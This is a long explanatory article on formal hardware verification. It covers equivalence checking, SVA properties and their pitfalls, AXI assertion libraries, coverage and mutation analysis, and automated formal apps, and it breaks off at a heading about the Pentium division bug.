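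The tool has to find these matching points itself. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, SAT sweeping. The tool first simulates both circuits on random inputs and records pairs of internal wires that always agreed as candidates. A solver then tries to prove each pair equal, working from the inputs towards the outputs, and the tool merges the pairs that are proved. In one industrial circuit, about a million random runs took less than a tenth of a second and left 113 candidate pairs.

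This method can fail on arithmetic circuits, because they contain long chains of XOR gates, which SAT solvers handle badly. Modern solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers agree. But two 16-bit numbers have only about four billion combinations, and a technique that evaluates them all in bulk took four minutes. Its memory use doubles with every added input, so it can't replace the solver on wider circuits. Chen and colleagues built a tool that chooses between the two techniques for each pair of wires. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than the checker in ABC, a widely used open-source tool.

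### When the registers no longer match

Some changes leave registers without a counterpart in the other version. Retiming, for example, moves registers across gates to shorten a slow path or save space. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) gives the example of an AND gate fed by two registers, a and b. The retimed circuit replaces them with a single register c that stores the gate's output. No register in the original matches c, but c = a ∧ b holds at the start and after every clock tick, and a tool can use this relation to complete the proof.

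Checking a given relation of this kind is about as hard as combinational checking, but finding one becomes difficult when synthesis has also rewritten the logic. To check sequential equivalence in general, the tool joins the two circuits, registers included, and has to prove that the flag stays at 0 in every reachable state. This is a model checking problem over the combined storage of both designs and, like reachability, it is PSPACE-complete.

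Seufert and Scholl use IC3 to prove that two versions of a design are equal, and they help it with guesses from simulation about which signals match. On retimed and resynthesized circuits, their tool did far better than rIC3, the competition winner. It performed about as well as ABC's sequential checker, and unlike ABC, it produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

Clock gating causes a similar problem. It saves power by stopping the clock to registers the circuit doesn't currently need. A multiplier's result register might take a new value at every tick in the original design, but only after a request in the gated one. Between requests the two registers differ, though no other block uses their contents. A register-by-register check would report a mismatch, while a sequential check can compare only the values that other blocks use.

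*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes how Intel's graphics designers used sequential checks for many kinds of edits. When a path was too slow, designers moved some of its logic to another pipeline stage and compared the result with the old code. When they added an instruction, they switched it off and checked that everything else still worked as before. They also checked "chicken bits", settings that disable a risky new feature if it malfunctions in the manufactured chip. With the feature disabled, the new design should match the old one exactly.

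When a comparison was too big for the tools, the team proved the largest blocks separately and left them out of the overall check, or looked for internal points that still matched. One script paired all the registers, discarded the pairs that didn't match, and used the rest as intermediate points in the proof.

Engineers can use the same check to supervise AI. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), language-model agents rewrite RTL to save power, and a sequential check compares each version with the original. If a version fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. A version that passes must also use less power, meet its timing target and add no more than 10% to the original area.

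### Comparing arithmetic hardware with a C program

Architects often write a model of an arithmetic block in C or C++ long before the RTL exists, and engineers can use that model as the reference. A C function has no clock, so if the hardware takes L clock cycles to produce a result, the tool compares the hardware's output with the function's result for the inputs from L cycles earlier.

Pouarz and Agrawal, in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, applied this method to Arm's Cortex-A processors. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation. Simulating every pair of 16-bit numbers takes 150 days of processor time, and simulating every 32-bit pair is infeasible. The equivalence check for 32-bit addition ran in under an hour. For 64-bit addition, the engineers sorted each of the two inputs into one of three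 classes: ordinary numbers, very small numbers, and special values such as zero and infinity. Checking the resulting nine cases took about five hours.

Multiplication needed more thought. The engineers first proved the C model and the RTL equal with all but the lowest two bits of one operand set to zero, then freed one more bit at a time. If the new bit N is 1, the product should grow by exactly 2^N times the other operand. The tool proved this for both the C model and the RTL, so if the two agreed at one width, they also agreed at the next. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, proving the core multiplier took 99 separate runs and about four hours.

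These comparisons find bugs that simulation misses. In *A Case Study on Formal Equivalence Verification Between a C/C++ Model*, Raia, Rigano and colleagues (2024) found such bugs within a few weeks in STMicroelectronics signal-processing blocks that had already passed simulation. The tool generated the basic comparison properties, but engineers still had to match up the inputs and outputs, identify the clock and specify which inputs were legal. For one block they also wrote properties by hand, shrank the numbers from 32 bits to 8 and 16, and replaced the floating-point units with simpler models. That proof therefore covers the block's control logic but not its full arithmetic.

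### How widely chip makers use it

According to Seger, Intel put the entire design through equivalence checking before sending it to the factory, and the tools were easy enough for every design engineer to run. KiranKumar and colleagues likewise wanted designers, including those with no background in formal methods, to run the check before releasing code. For the graphics arithmetic, comparing new code with an already proven version took less than an hour on one machine, whereas repeating the full proofs took three to five days on ten.

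Beyond Intel, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) names Conformal and Synopsys Formality as widely used commercial checkers. Tech Design Forum's *Doc Formal* says the most notable use of equivalence checking is comparing RTL with a netlist, and that comparing designs before and after power-saving changes is common practice. Pouarz and Agrawal, one of whom worked for a tool vendor, say the industry has adopted sequential checking most for floating-point units.

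No public survey gives an adoption rate for equivalence checking. The Wilson Research Group figures exclude it, although vendors began selling it as "formal verification" in the mid-1990s, according to a post on the Siemens blog.

### The earlier version is the specification

Equivalence checking takes little effort, largely because the earlier version of the design serves as the specification and defines the correct output for every input. KiranKumar and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to write complex assertions, and that mismatches are easier to debug because they already know the reference code.

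Using a reference model as the specification saves work only if someone has already built the model. Arm's C model had already been used for years on several projects. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write RTL and correct it using counterexamples from a comparison with a C model. For HiFloat8, a recent 8-bit number format used in AI chips, the researchers had to write the C models by hand.

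C models also take work to maintain, and C treats some operations differently from hardware. *Formal that "Floats" High* (Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde, 2025) avoids these problems by using a simple RTL adder as the reference for an optimized one, though the reference must still be of high quality.

If the reference contains a mistake, any design proved equivalent to it contains the same mistake. *CREST* (Tiemeyer, Melham and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports that a floating-point adder meets the standard "if and only if the specification is standard compliant". A team can check the reference first. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2016) describes comparing Arm's C model with a separate model of the floating-point standard before using it to check a graphics processor. The C model passed, and the check then showed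 that the processor's RTL computed minimum and maximum incorrectly when both inputs were "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

*Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) shows how a shared misreading can make the comparison miss errors. Kubavat's tool translates RTL into C++, and its first checker approved two wrong translations. One source design added two 8-bit numbers and halved the sum. For 255 and 255 the sum is 510, but the RTL keeps only the low eight bits, 254, and halves that to get 127. The C++ kept the full sum and gave 255. The checker missed the difference because it applied the hardware language's rules to the C++, so both versions appeared to drop the extra bit.

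Kubavat's replacement checker applies the rules of C++ and rejects this translation, even though the C++ result, 255, is the true average of 255 and 255. If the designer wanted an average, the RTL is wrong, but an equivalence check does not test whether the RTL does what the designer wanted. Seger's diagram of the design process shows solid formal links from the RTL down to the layout, but question marks at the earlier stage where architects turn their ideas into RTL. At that stage there is often no earlier version to compare with, so engineers have to state the required behaviour themselves.

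## How do engineers write down what a block must do?

Engineers state what a block must do as a list of properties, most often in SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA). The arbiter's mutual exclusion rule takes one line:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) !(g1 && g2));
```

The last part is the rule that g1 and g2 must not both be 1. `@(posedge clk)` tells the tool to check the rule once per tick, when the clock signal rises. `disable iff (!rst_n)` suspends the check during reset, when the signals don't have meaningful values yet. The exclamation mark is there because this reset signal is active when it is 0. Engineers can state the clock and reset once for a whole file, so the examples below leave them out.

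### Properties that span several ticks

Most requirements relate events at different ticks. SVA has a compact notation for this:

```
r1 ##2 g1        // r1 now and g1 two ticks later
r1 ##[1:4] g1    // r1 now and g1 at some point one to four ticks later
r1[*3]           // r1 at three ticks in a row
r1 |-> g1        // whenever r1 is 1, g1 is 1 at the same tick
r1 |=> g1        // whenever r1 is 1, g1 is 1 at the next tick
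```

The first three lines are sequences, which describe a pattern over time. The last two are implications, which require the right side to hold only when the left side has occurred. If the left side is a sequence, the overlapping form `|->` starts checking the right side at the tick where the left side ends, and the non-overlapping form `|=>` starts one tick later.

Beginners often leave out the implication. The tool starts a new check at every tick, so asserting the sequence `r1 ##1 g1` by itself requires client 1 to request at every tick. In the university lecture *Introduction to SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA)*, Foster (2020) therefore warns students never to assert a sequence on its own.

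A realistic rule can still be short. A memory chip needs some time between a write to one of its banks and the "precharge" command that closes the bank's open row. YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*, a tutorial from a maker of verification tools, uses a 15-tick version of this rule. In simplified form it reads:

```
write |-> ##1 (!precharge)[*15]
```

SVA combines linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", with regular expressions, which describe patterns. Foster shows that it needs both, because linear temporal logic can't express that a signal is 1 at every even tick, and regular expressions can't express that a signal eventually stays 1 forever.

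### Assert, assume and cover

An engineer must tell the tool how to use each property. With `assert`, the tool tries to prove that the property holds in every legal run. With `assume`, it considers only runs in which the property holds, which is how engineers describe the inputs a block will receive. With `cover`, it looks for one run in which the described behaviour happens.

Suppose the arbiter has to grant every request within four cycles. For client 1, an engineer might write:

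```
a_response: assert property ($rose(r1) |-> ##[1:4] g1);
```

`$rose(r1)` is true at a tick where r1 has just changed from 0 to 1. If that happens at tick 10, g1 must be 1 at least once during ticks 11 to 14. Without `$rose`, every tick with r1 at 1 would start a new deadline, including the tick when the grant arrives and the client hasn't yet had time to withdraw the request.

The correct arbiter from earlier fails this property. In the counterexample, client 1 raises its request while client 2 holds the token, and withdraws it one tick later, just as the token arrives. The arbiter doesn't remember requests, so client 1 never gets a grant. The engineer now has to find out whose fault this is. If the clients' documentation promises that they keep requesting until they get a grant, the arbiter is fine and the tool needs to know about the promise:

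```
m_hold: assume property (r1 && !g1 |=> r1);
```

With this assumption the proof succeeds, and the grant in fact always comes within two ticks.

But a block that grants access to everyone all the time also passes `a_response`. Mutual exclusion rules that block out, but not one that grants access to clients 1 and 2 in turn without looking at their requests. The engineer has to add that nobody gets a grant without asking:

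```
a_mutex: assert property (!(g1 && g2));
a_asked: assert property (g1 |-> $past(r1));
```

`$past(r1)` is the value of r1 one tick earlier. With the other properties copied for client 2, the specification has five assertions and two assumptions. The circuit it describes has four bits of storage.

Small changes in wording can change which designs pass. Lecture slides from Santa Clara University give a similar example that requires the acknowledgement to *rise* within three cycles. An acknowledgement stuck at 1 fails that version, but one that flips at every tick regardless of requests still passes.

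### Proofs that prove nothing

Suppose an engineer adds `assume property (!r1)` to study client 2 alone and forgets to remove it. The tool then proves `a_response` for client 1 on any arbiter, even one with g1 permanently wired to 0. Under that assumption client 1 never makes a request, so no request goes unanswered. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. Siemens lists two other causes: a property whose left side contradicts itself, and a property about behaviour that the design doesn't have.

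Vacuous passes are fairly easy to find. The tool can check whether the left side ever occurs, and an engineer can do the same with `cover property ($rose(r1))`.

An assumption that excludes only some real inputs is harder to notice. Take an arbiter that always prefers client 1:

g1′ = r1
g2′ = r2 ∧ ¬r1

If client 1 keeps requesting, client 2 waits forever. An engineer who believes that clients withdraw their request after each grant might write `assume property (g1 |=> !r1)`. Client 1 then has to pause after each grant, and the tool proves that client 2 always gets its grant within three ticks. The proof isn't vacuous, because both clients do make requests. But if client 1 is a display controller that requests for hundreds of ticks in a row, the assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply to the real chip. The engineer could have caught the problem by asking the tool for a run in which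 client 1 requests for ten consecutive ticks, `cover property (r1[*10])`, which the tool would have reported as impossible.

*The Role of Coverage in Formal Verification, Part 2* (TeamVerify, 2011), a blog post from the tool maker Cadence, shows how easily this happens. The engineer wants to assume that once an input `a` goes up, it stays up for one to five more cycles and then drops as `b` goes up. The first attempt assumes a bare sequence, so a new copy of the pattern starts at every cycle, and `a` soon has to be both 1 and 0. No run satisfies this, and the tool reports a conflict. The second attempt uses an implication that starts the pattern whenever `a` is 1. The check for vacuity now passes, because `a` can stay at 0. But whenever `a` is 1, it must also be 1 in the next cycle, while the pattern also requires it to drop eventually. This leaves only runs in which `a` never goes up, so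 a proof under this assumption would not cover the behaviour the engineer was trying to describe. The third attempt works because it starts the pattern only when `a` goes up.

Formal tools do not check whether an assumption is true of the real inputs. Simulation can expose a false assumption, but only in the cases someone runs, so careful teams also prove their assumptions about the neighbouring blocks. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* describes how Intel did this for the Pentium 4 in the early 2000s. The project produced about 14,000 specifications, and a management system tracked every assumption until someone had proved it.

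Design & Reuse's *Formal Verification IPs* estimates that building a robust environment, which mostly means writing the assumptions, takes up to 80% of the time spent on formal verification. The figure comes from a company that sells ready-made environments, so it may be too high, but O'Leary also saw this work as an obstacle.

### How SVA became the common language

In *From Church and Prior to PSL*, Vardi (2008) traces the ideas behind property languages to logicians of the 1950s. By about 2000, several companies had used these ideas to develop their own languages, which made it hard to share properties or move them between tools. Accellera, an industry standards body, held a competition to choose a common language. The finalists were IBM's Sugar, Intel's ForSpec, Motorola's CBV and Verisity's e. Gordon, a computer scientist at Cambridge, records that Sugar won the final vote in April 2002.

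Sugar began as a readable shorthand for a branching-time logic, which can express that it is always *possible* to reach some state from any other. A simulator follows one run at a time, so it can't show what else might have happened. According to Doulos' *The Development of PSL/Sugar*, the language moved to linear temporal logic because this suited simulation better and was accessible to more people. Globes reported that more than 40 people at over 20 companies helped Accellera turn Sugar into the Property Specification Language (PSL). The IEEE standardized PSL as IEEE 1850 in October 2005, according to *A Practical Introduction to PSL*.

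PSL was meant to work with any design language, while a second Accellera committee was working on assertions for the next version of one such language, Verilog. Design & Reuse's *Intel pushes assertion language as EDA standard* reports that the company Verplex donated its Open Verification Library (OVL) to the Verilog effort. A designer places an OVL checker next to the circuit like any other component and connects the signals, without having to learn a property language. The new version of Verilog became SystemVerilog (IEEE 1800), and its built-in assertions are called SVA.

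YosysHQ attributes SVA's success to this integration. Tools had treated earlier assertions as comments with a special meaning. Cadence's example above starts with `//psl`, and `//` marks a comment in Verilog. SVA assertions are part of the code, and the standard defines their meaning, so different tools should give the same answer. Expressive power probably mattered less, since PSL also combines linear temporal logic with regular expressions. Tech Design Forums' *Assertion-based verification* says PSL survives mainly among engineers who use VHDL, a rival design language. They had less to gain from assertions built into SystemVerilog.

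### One library for both sides of an interface

Blocks from different companies often share a chip, so they need a common protocol for exchanging data. Arm's AXI, a widely used protocol, connects managers, such as processors, to subordinates, such as memories, through five channels: write requests, write data, write responses, read requests and read data.

Each channel has a VALID signal from the sender and a READY signal from the receiver. The sender raises VALID when it has something to send, the receiver raises READY when it can accept it, and the transfer takes place at a tick when both are 1. Arm (2025), the current specification, requires the sender to keep VALID up and its information unchanged until then. (Newer designs can instead use a system of credits that the receiver hands out in advance.) In SVA the two requirements are:

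```
valid && !ready |=> valid
valid && !ready |=> $stable(data)
```

`$stable(data)` means that the data is the same as it was one tick earlier. If the sender could change the data, a receiver that had started to act on one address might finish with a different one.

The same rules can serve as assertions or assumptions, depending on which block an engineer is verifying. An open-source AXI library from YosysHQ makes this a setting:

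| Block under test | Rules for the sender | Rules for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | assert | assume |
| Receiver | assume | assert |
| Both, connected | assert | assert |

An engineer verifying a memory can therefore use the library in place of the processor. The tool tries every behaviour the protocol allows a processor, which is usually far more than any particular processor would do. A memory that passes should work with any manager that follows the protocol.

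YosysHQ recommends verifying both sides. For rules like these, the two proofs can rely on each other without circularity. If the connected blocks ever broke a rule, there would be a first tick at which one of them did so. Its neighbour would have kept every rule until then, and because AXI forbids an output from depending on an input within the same tick, the neighbour's behaviour at that tick couldn't have caused the violation. The proof for the block that broke the rule already excludes this case.

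### What a real library contains

Arm itself writes and maintains a library of AXI assertions. In 2006 it published the first version, which covered an earlier generation of the protocol, in both SystemVerilog and OVL. Arm (2006) offered the source code royalty-free and advertised it as a "golden" reference. Arm's *AMBA 4 AXI4, AXI4-Lite, and AXI4-Stream Protocol Assertions* (2012) lists 141 rules for the full AXI4 protocol, nearly all with a reference to the relevant part of the specification. It also lists ten checks on the library's own settings and bookkeeping.

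Most of the rules are very simple. Thirty-nine of them state the requirement to hold a signal until the transfer, one for each signal it applies to. Another 47 forbid signals from having an unknown value, which simulators write as X, when the value matters. A few of the others are more complex. For example, a burst of transfers must not cross a boundary between 4-kilobyte blocks of addresses, and the number of data items must match the length the manager specified.

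Eight of the 141 rules are only recommendations, and under five of these, a receiver should raise READY within a set number of cycles, 16 by default. Without a rule like this, a receiver that never accepts anything, the counterpart of the arbiter that always grants, would satisfy the handshake rules.

Companies also use these rules outside formal verification. The chip maker Xilinx turned Arm's assertions into a circuit that watches for violations (*AXI Protocol Checker v1.1*, 2016). AMD's *SI-Side Mode Protocol Violation Faults* (2025) describes a "firewall" that blocks traffic in a running chip when the traffic breaks certain rules, which have almost the same names as in Arm's library. Tool vendors supply libraries for other protocols. *Bridging the Gap*, a Synopsys presentation by Raheja, Gupta and Migliorin (2025), lists more than a dozen, from complex protocols that keep processor caches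 consistent to simple ones for connecting peripheral chips.

A library spares its users from having to interpret the protocol's English specification, which is difficult. An independent engineer who wrote AXI properties from the specification says on his blog that many parts of it left him "quite confused" (ZipCPU, 2019). YosysHQ also worked without Arm's help and warns that it may have misread the specification. To look for misreadings, it ran its rules alongside Arm's published assertions and found no disagreements. It then used the library on a simple AXI component and found that one of the signals in a read request could change before the receiver had accepted the request, which the hold rule forbids.

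Having Arm's own version to compare with is a considerable advantage. Everyone who builds an AXI block needs the same rules, so many others can use one company's work on them. Properties about the inside of a particular block have far fewer users, though some reuse is still possible. Schubert reports that Intel reused significant parts of its Pentium 4 specifications on later designs, where new proofs took less than half the original time.

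### Have they written enough properties?

A block can satisfy every property in a list and still do something nobody wants. Suppose a designer changes the arbiter so that each client keeps the token for two ticks instead of one. All five assertions still hold, since a waiting client gets its grant within three ticks. But a client that gets a grant on the first of its two ticks still has its request up, because it needs a tick to react. The arbiter treats this as a new request and grants access again, after the client has dropped its request. This is a serious bug if a grant triggers a payment or a write, and excluding it requires another property, `g1 |=> !g1`.

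Engineers have two main ways of looking for such gaps. The simpler one is formal coverage, which measures how much of the design the verification has touched. It checks whether the tool can reach each line of the RTL under the given assumptions. If it can't, the assumptions may be too strict. It also checks whether each part of the design can influence at least one assertion. If the engineer has written `a_response` for client 1 and forgotten client 2, the tool will show that no assertion depends on `g2`. A stricter version of this second check counts only the parts of the design that the proofs needed.

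Coverage is useful mainly for showing when a set of properties leaves much of a design unchecked. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) had a language model write properties for a small adder from deliberately vague descriptions. The tool proved all of them, but they covered only 16% of the design in one case and 7.5% in another. High coverage is less informative. In the same paper, sets of AI-written assertions for two larger designs reached 70% to 86% coverage, although between a fifth and a third of the assertions were vacuous. Even a sound assertion may depend on logic without checking much about it. For example, `a_mutex` depends on every bit in the arbiter, but an arbiter that never grants anything would pass it.

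Mutation tests the specification more directly. A tool makes a small change to the design, such as replacing an AND with an OR or fixing a signal at 0, and runs the proofs again. If no assertion fails, the altered design also satisfies the specification. Suppose the tool changes the arbiter's rule g1′ = r1 ∧ t1 to g1′ = t1, so that client 1 gets a grant whenever it has the token. `a_response` and `a_mutex` both still hold, which shows the engineer that `a_asked` is missing.

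Not every surviving mutation reveals a gap. If the tool changes the design so that client 2 starts with the token instead of client 1, all the properties still hold, because which client goes first doesn't matter. An engineer has to look at each surviving mutation and decide whether the difference matters. Rerunning the proofs for every mutation can also take a long time on a large design.

Coverage and mutation both start from the design, so neither can detect a requirement that the designers overlooked. If the written requirements give urgent requests priority over all others, but the arbiter has no logic for them, there is no line to cover and nothing to mutate. Every existing line may still be covered and every mutation caught.

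They also cannot detect a property that is wrong in the same way as the design. In another of Mali and Karfa's examples, a designer writes an adder whose carry logic ignores the incoming carry. Anyone who writes the properties by reading that code will probably assert the faulty rule. The proof will then succeed, and any mutation that repairs the carry will look like a bug. Mali and Karfa therefore recommend deriving properties from the specification and using the RTL only for signal names.

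Teams often don't try to specify everything. For the Pentium 4, Intel aimed to verify the most critical 25% of properties in two-thirds of the design before the first chips came back from the factory. Schubert says it exceeded that goal. Somebody had to think of the properties and decide which were critical. Engineers usually do this by going through the written requirements one at a time and noting which property covers each. This can reveal an urgent-request rule that no property covers, but only if an architect remembered to write the rule down.

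## Which properties can a tool write by itself?

A formal app can generate the properties for some kinds of fault. It reads the design, and sometimes a table from the engineer, then fills in a template everywhere it applies, which can produce thousands of properties. The app tries to prove these with the same algorithms that handle hand-written properties, and gives a counterexample for each one that fails. Hogan (2016), in *16 Formal Apps that make Formal easy for us non-Formal engineers*, counted 16 categories of formal app on the market.

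### From a table row to a counterexample

Connectivity apps check that engineers have wired a chip's blocks together correctly. A large chip has more signals than pins, so several signals share a pin and a mode setting selects one of them. Yang, Das and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Connections at SoC-level*, describe how the chip maker MediaTek checks this wiring. Each row of a table gives a source, a destination, the condition under which the connection applies, and a name for the check:

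```
u_cksys.tck, u_io.PAD_MCK.O, {gpio_mode==1}, a1
```

So whenever the mode is 1, the signal `tck` from the block `u_cksys` must reach the pin MCK. In SVA, the row becomes:

```
a1: assert property (gpio_mode == 1 |-> u_io.PAD_MCK.O == u_cksys.tck);
```

Suppose the pin also serves a signal called `uart`, and the designer types the wrong mode number:

```
assign mck_pin = (gpio_mode == 2) ? tck : uart;   // should be 1
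```

This line sends `tck` to the pin in mode 2 and `uart` in every other mode. The counterexample takes a single tick:

| gpio_mode | tck | uart | Value at the pin | Value the table requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The engineer still has to find out whether the RTL or the table is wrong, since the row may contain the wrong mode. *ConnChecker* (Do, Nguyen and Luu, 2026) lists incorrect tables, RTL bugs and missing constraints as possible causes of a failure. On two Infineon chips, tracing one failure by hand along the longest paths took 20 to 30 minutes. A tool that tests such a path one segment at a time reduced this to five to eight minutes.

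A pass can also mislead. If both ends of the connection are stuck at 0 by mistake, they are always equal and `a1` holds. Ranerup and Handover, in *Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies*, therefore add cover properties to confirm that the pin can change:

```
cover property (gpio_mode == 1 && $stable(gpio_mode) && $rose(u_io.PAD_MCK.O));
```

The `$stable` condition is there because switching modes could flip the pin even if `tck` never changes. An equality also doesn't show which signal is the source, so MediaTek's app separately checks that a path leads from the source to the destination.

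MediaTek's chip had 64 million bits of register storage. Ordinary property checking on the whole chip, without manual simplification, produced no result within 24 hours. The app checked 4,732 pin connections in three hours and found that one failed. It could do this because each connection involves only a small part of the chip and few registers, so the app can ignore the rest.

Ranerup and Handover describe a similar project at ST-Ericsson, which made chips for mobile phones. Its full set of 10,000 properties could have filled 100,000 lines of code. Engineers had spent several person-months writing such properties by hand, but scripts produced hundreds within seconds. The checks found about 100 bugs in one new design, although nobody on the team was an expert in formal verification.

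### Control registers

Software configures a block by writing to its control registers, and reads them to find out what the block is doing. Many companies describe these registers in a machine-readable file that gives each one's address, value after reset and access policy, such as read-only or cleared when software writes a 1.

From this file, an app generates properties such as that a register has the right value after reset, that software can read back what it wrote, and that a read-only register ignores writes. Zhang, Olmos and Naik (2024), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator*, include a template requiring a register to keep its value when nothing writes to it. In simplified form:

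```
!bus_write && !internal_write |=> value == $past(value)
```

*Leveraging Formal to Verify SoC Register Map*, by Elaydi and Barandiaran, describes a bug that simulation missed at the chip maker Marvell. Two registers had the same address. A write reached both, but a read returned the value of the wrong one. Marvell's tests wrote a value and read it back, so they always passed. The formal check of the reset value failed once the tool could insert other activity before the first read.

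Someone has to write the templates, but only once. Zhang's team at Infineon spent about 80 person-days on theirs, for a program that generates register blocks in many configurations. Verifying a configuration then took 3 person-days instead of 20, so by the fifth configuration the templates had saved more time than they took to write. The team found eleven bugs in the generator, which the company had already verified by simulation. Two of them were mistakes in the specification, revealed by comparing it with the RTL.

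### Unknown values

A register without a reset may start as either 0 or 1, so simulators give it the value X. But they treat an `if` condition with the value X as false. In *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*, Zhao, Yan and Feng give the example of a counter that stands at 7 when its enable signal becomes X. In simulation the counter stays at 7, but in silicon the enable signal may be 1, and then the counter rolls over to 0. The simulation shows only one of the two possible behaviours, so it can hide a bug.

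An X app reads the RTL and generates properties stating that no X can reach a clock, a reset, an output or the condition of an `if` statement. The engineer has to describe the clocks, the resets and any sources of X that the RTL doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues at Broadcom also ran a less demanding automatic check for reads beyond the end of an array, which return X in simulation, and it helped them find an unintended X. They recommend applying the full X app only to the blocks where X values arise, because it runs into the usual capacity limits on a whole chip.

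### Deadlock

Many blocks contain a state machine, a set of registers that records which step of a task the block has reached. A deadlock app finds the state machines in the RTL and generates a property for each state, such as:

```
assert property (s_eventually (state != BUSY));
```

This property requires the block to leave the state `BUSY` at some point. It catches a state with no way out, which can happen when the designer forgets to handle an error response.

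The property also fails if `BUSY` is waiting for an input, because the tool can withhold that input forever. An article in Semiconductor Engineering describes engineers generating similar properties for a processor's cache. They quickly got many failures, and in all of them the cache could still have left the state. They would have needed a property requiring that an exit always remain *possible*. SVA can't express this, but the branching-time logic behind the early versions of Sugar can.

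A check for deadlocks between several state machines is harder to turn into an app. Murphy points out that the check for a single machine is simple enough to be standard, but the ways machines can block each other depend on the design.

### Unreachable code

Teams measure how much of the RTL their simulations have exercised, and some lines are always missed. An app generates a cover property for each of these lines and looks for a run that reaches it. If the app finds one, an engineer can base a new test on that run. If it proves that no such run exists, the team can stop trying to reach the line.

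An unreachable line may also be a sign of a bug. If `count` has eight bits, it can't exceed 255, so the code inside `if (count == 300)` can never run. The designer has probably made the counter too small. But in the correct arbiter, a line that raises an alarm when `g1` and `g2` are both 1 is also unreachable, as it should be. The app reports both lines the same way, so an engineer has to look at them.

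### Clock-domain crossing

A clock-domain crossing app reads the RTL and a list of the chip's clocks, and finds every signal that passes between parts with unrelated clocks. It checks that each crossing has a suitable circuit to receive the signal, such as two flops in a row. This is mostly an inspection of the circuit's structure, but some rules concern behaviour. If a number crosses as several separate bits, for example, at most one bit should change per tick:

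```
$countones(ptr ^ $past(ptr)) <= 1
```

An ordinary counter violates this rule when it goes from 3 (binary 011) to 4 (100). All three bits change, so the receiver could read any number from 0 to 7. Designers avoid this by using a code in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Zhang and colleagues used a separate tool of this kind to find one of the eleven bugs they reported, a fault at a crossing.

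### Where the intent comes from

Apps don't need a person to write each property because somebody has already supplied the intent. Some of that intent is common to practically all designs. Nobody wants a block to lock up or a clock to have an unknown value, so a tool vendor can write one template and sell it to every chip maker.

Other properties depend on the particular chip but restate information that the company recorded for another purpose. The list of clocks usually exists already, because timing analysis needs it. At ST-Ericsson, engineers also used a spreadsheet of 3,500 connections to generate the RTL that wires the blocks together. Checking the RTL against that spreadsheet can still catch errors, though not mistakes in the spreadsheet itself. Ranerup and Handover note that the generating scripts can have bugs, and that engineers sometimes change the RTL later without regenerating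 it.

A table is necessary whenever more than one way of wiring the blocks would make a sensible circuit. In the open-source chip OpenTitan, four cryptographic blocks each use a separate input of the clock manager to signal that they are idle. lowRISC, the organisation behind the chip, requires the blocks to be connected to these inputs in a fixed order. If a designer swapped two of the connections, the clock manager could stop the clock of a block that was still working. A tool can't determine the right order from the RTL alone.

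This approach works best on regular designs with complete tables. For one ST-Ericsson subsystem, engineers had to edit about 1,100 of 6,200 generated assertions by hand, because the tables lacked information or the design had too many special cases. The company gradually made more of its specifications machine-readable. It took longest to get teams at different sites to build similar things in the same way, because changing an established design is expensive.

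Register descriptions are often incomplete too. *Register Verification* notes that they may omit details such as when the hardware itself can change a register. It proposes starting without a specification. The tool works out how each register behaves, and the designer checks whether that behavior was intended. The designer doesn't have to write the description, but still needs to know what it should say.

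### What apps cannot check

No app has any information about what a particular block is for, beyond what its tables contain. Take an arbiter with these rules:

g1′ = r1
g2′ = r2

An arbiter that grants every request, even when both clients ask at once, could pass every app described here. Its wires may all go to the right places, its registers may have known values after reset, no state may trap it, every line of its code may be reachable, and it may have only one clock. It would still let two clients use the same memory at the same tick. The same circuit would be correct if each client had its own memory. Only a property such as `a_mutex` distinguishes the two cases, and someone who knows about the shared memory has to write it.

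### How much of formal verification do apps account for?

Murphy estimates that apps make up about half of reported formal use, a figure given after a conversation with the head of Axiomise, a formal verification company. The article gives no method for the estimate, but the 2022 figures in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* support it. In those figures, 32% of designs used apps and 35% used property checking, so apps make up 48% of the two combined.

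Many teams use both apps and property checking, so it doesn't follow that half of the teams using formal verification write no properties. Siemens reported that in the 2012 survey, about 32% of participants used at least one of the two, and about 5% used only apps. Only about one formal user in six therefore relied on apps alone. That share may have risen since, because the use of apps has grown faster than property checking.

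The share also depends on what one counts, and apps probably write far more properties than people do. The arbiter's specification has five assertions, while one of MediaTek's runs generated 173,981 checks that a reset signal reaches every register it should. In that run, 70,010 checks failed. Yang and colleagues don't explain why, but registers that the reset was never meant to reach, or a mistake in the setup, are more likely causes than 70,010 separate bugs.

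The kind of app matters more than the exact share in judging whether formal specification is routine in hardware. An engineer who fills in a connectivity table has written a formal specification, even without knowing any SVA, while one who runs a deadlock app has specified nothing about the block. The table counts because each row has an exact meaning that a tool can check, but it covers only the wiring. Stating what a block should do is still harder and less common, so Raheja and colleagues advise teams to begin with apps and leave property checking to the last of three stages.

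## How did the Pentium division bug lead to proofs about arithmetic hardware?

Engineers must work out what most hardware blocks should do before they can prove anything about them, but an industry standard has defined the correct result of each basic arithmetic operation since 1985. Chip makers rarely used that definition in proofs until 1994, when customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, say that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification at the company "ever since".

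### The missing table entries

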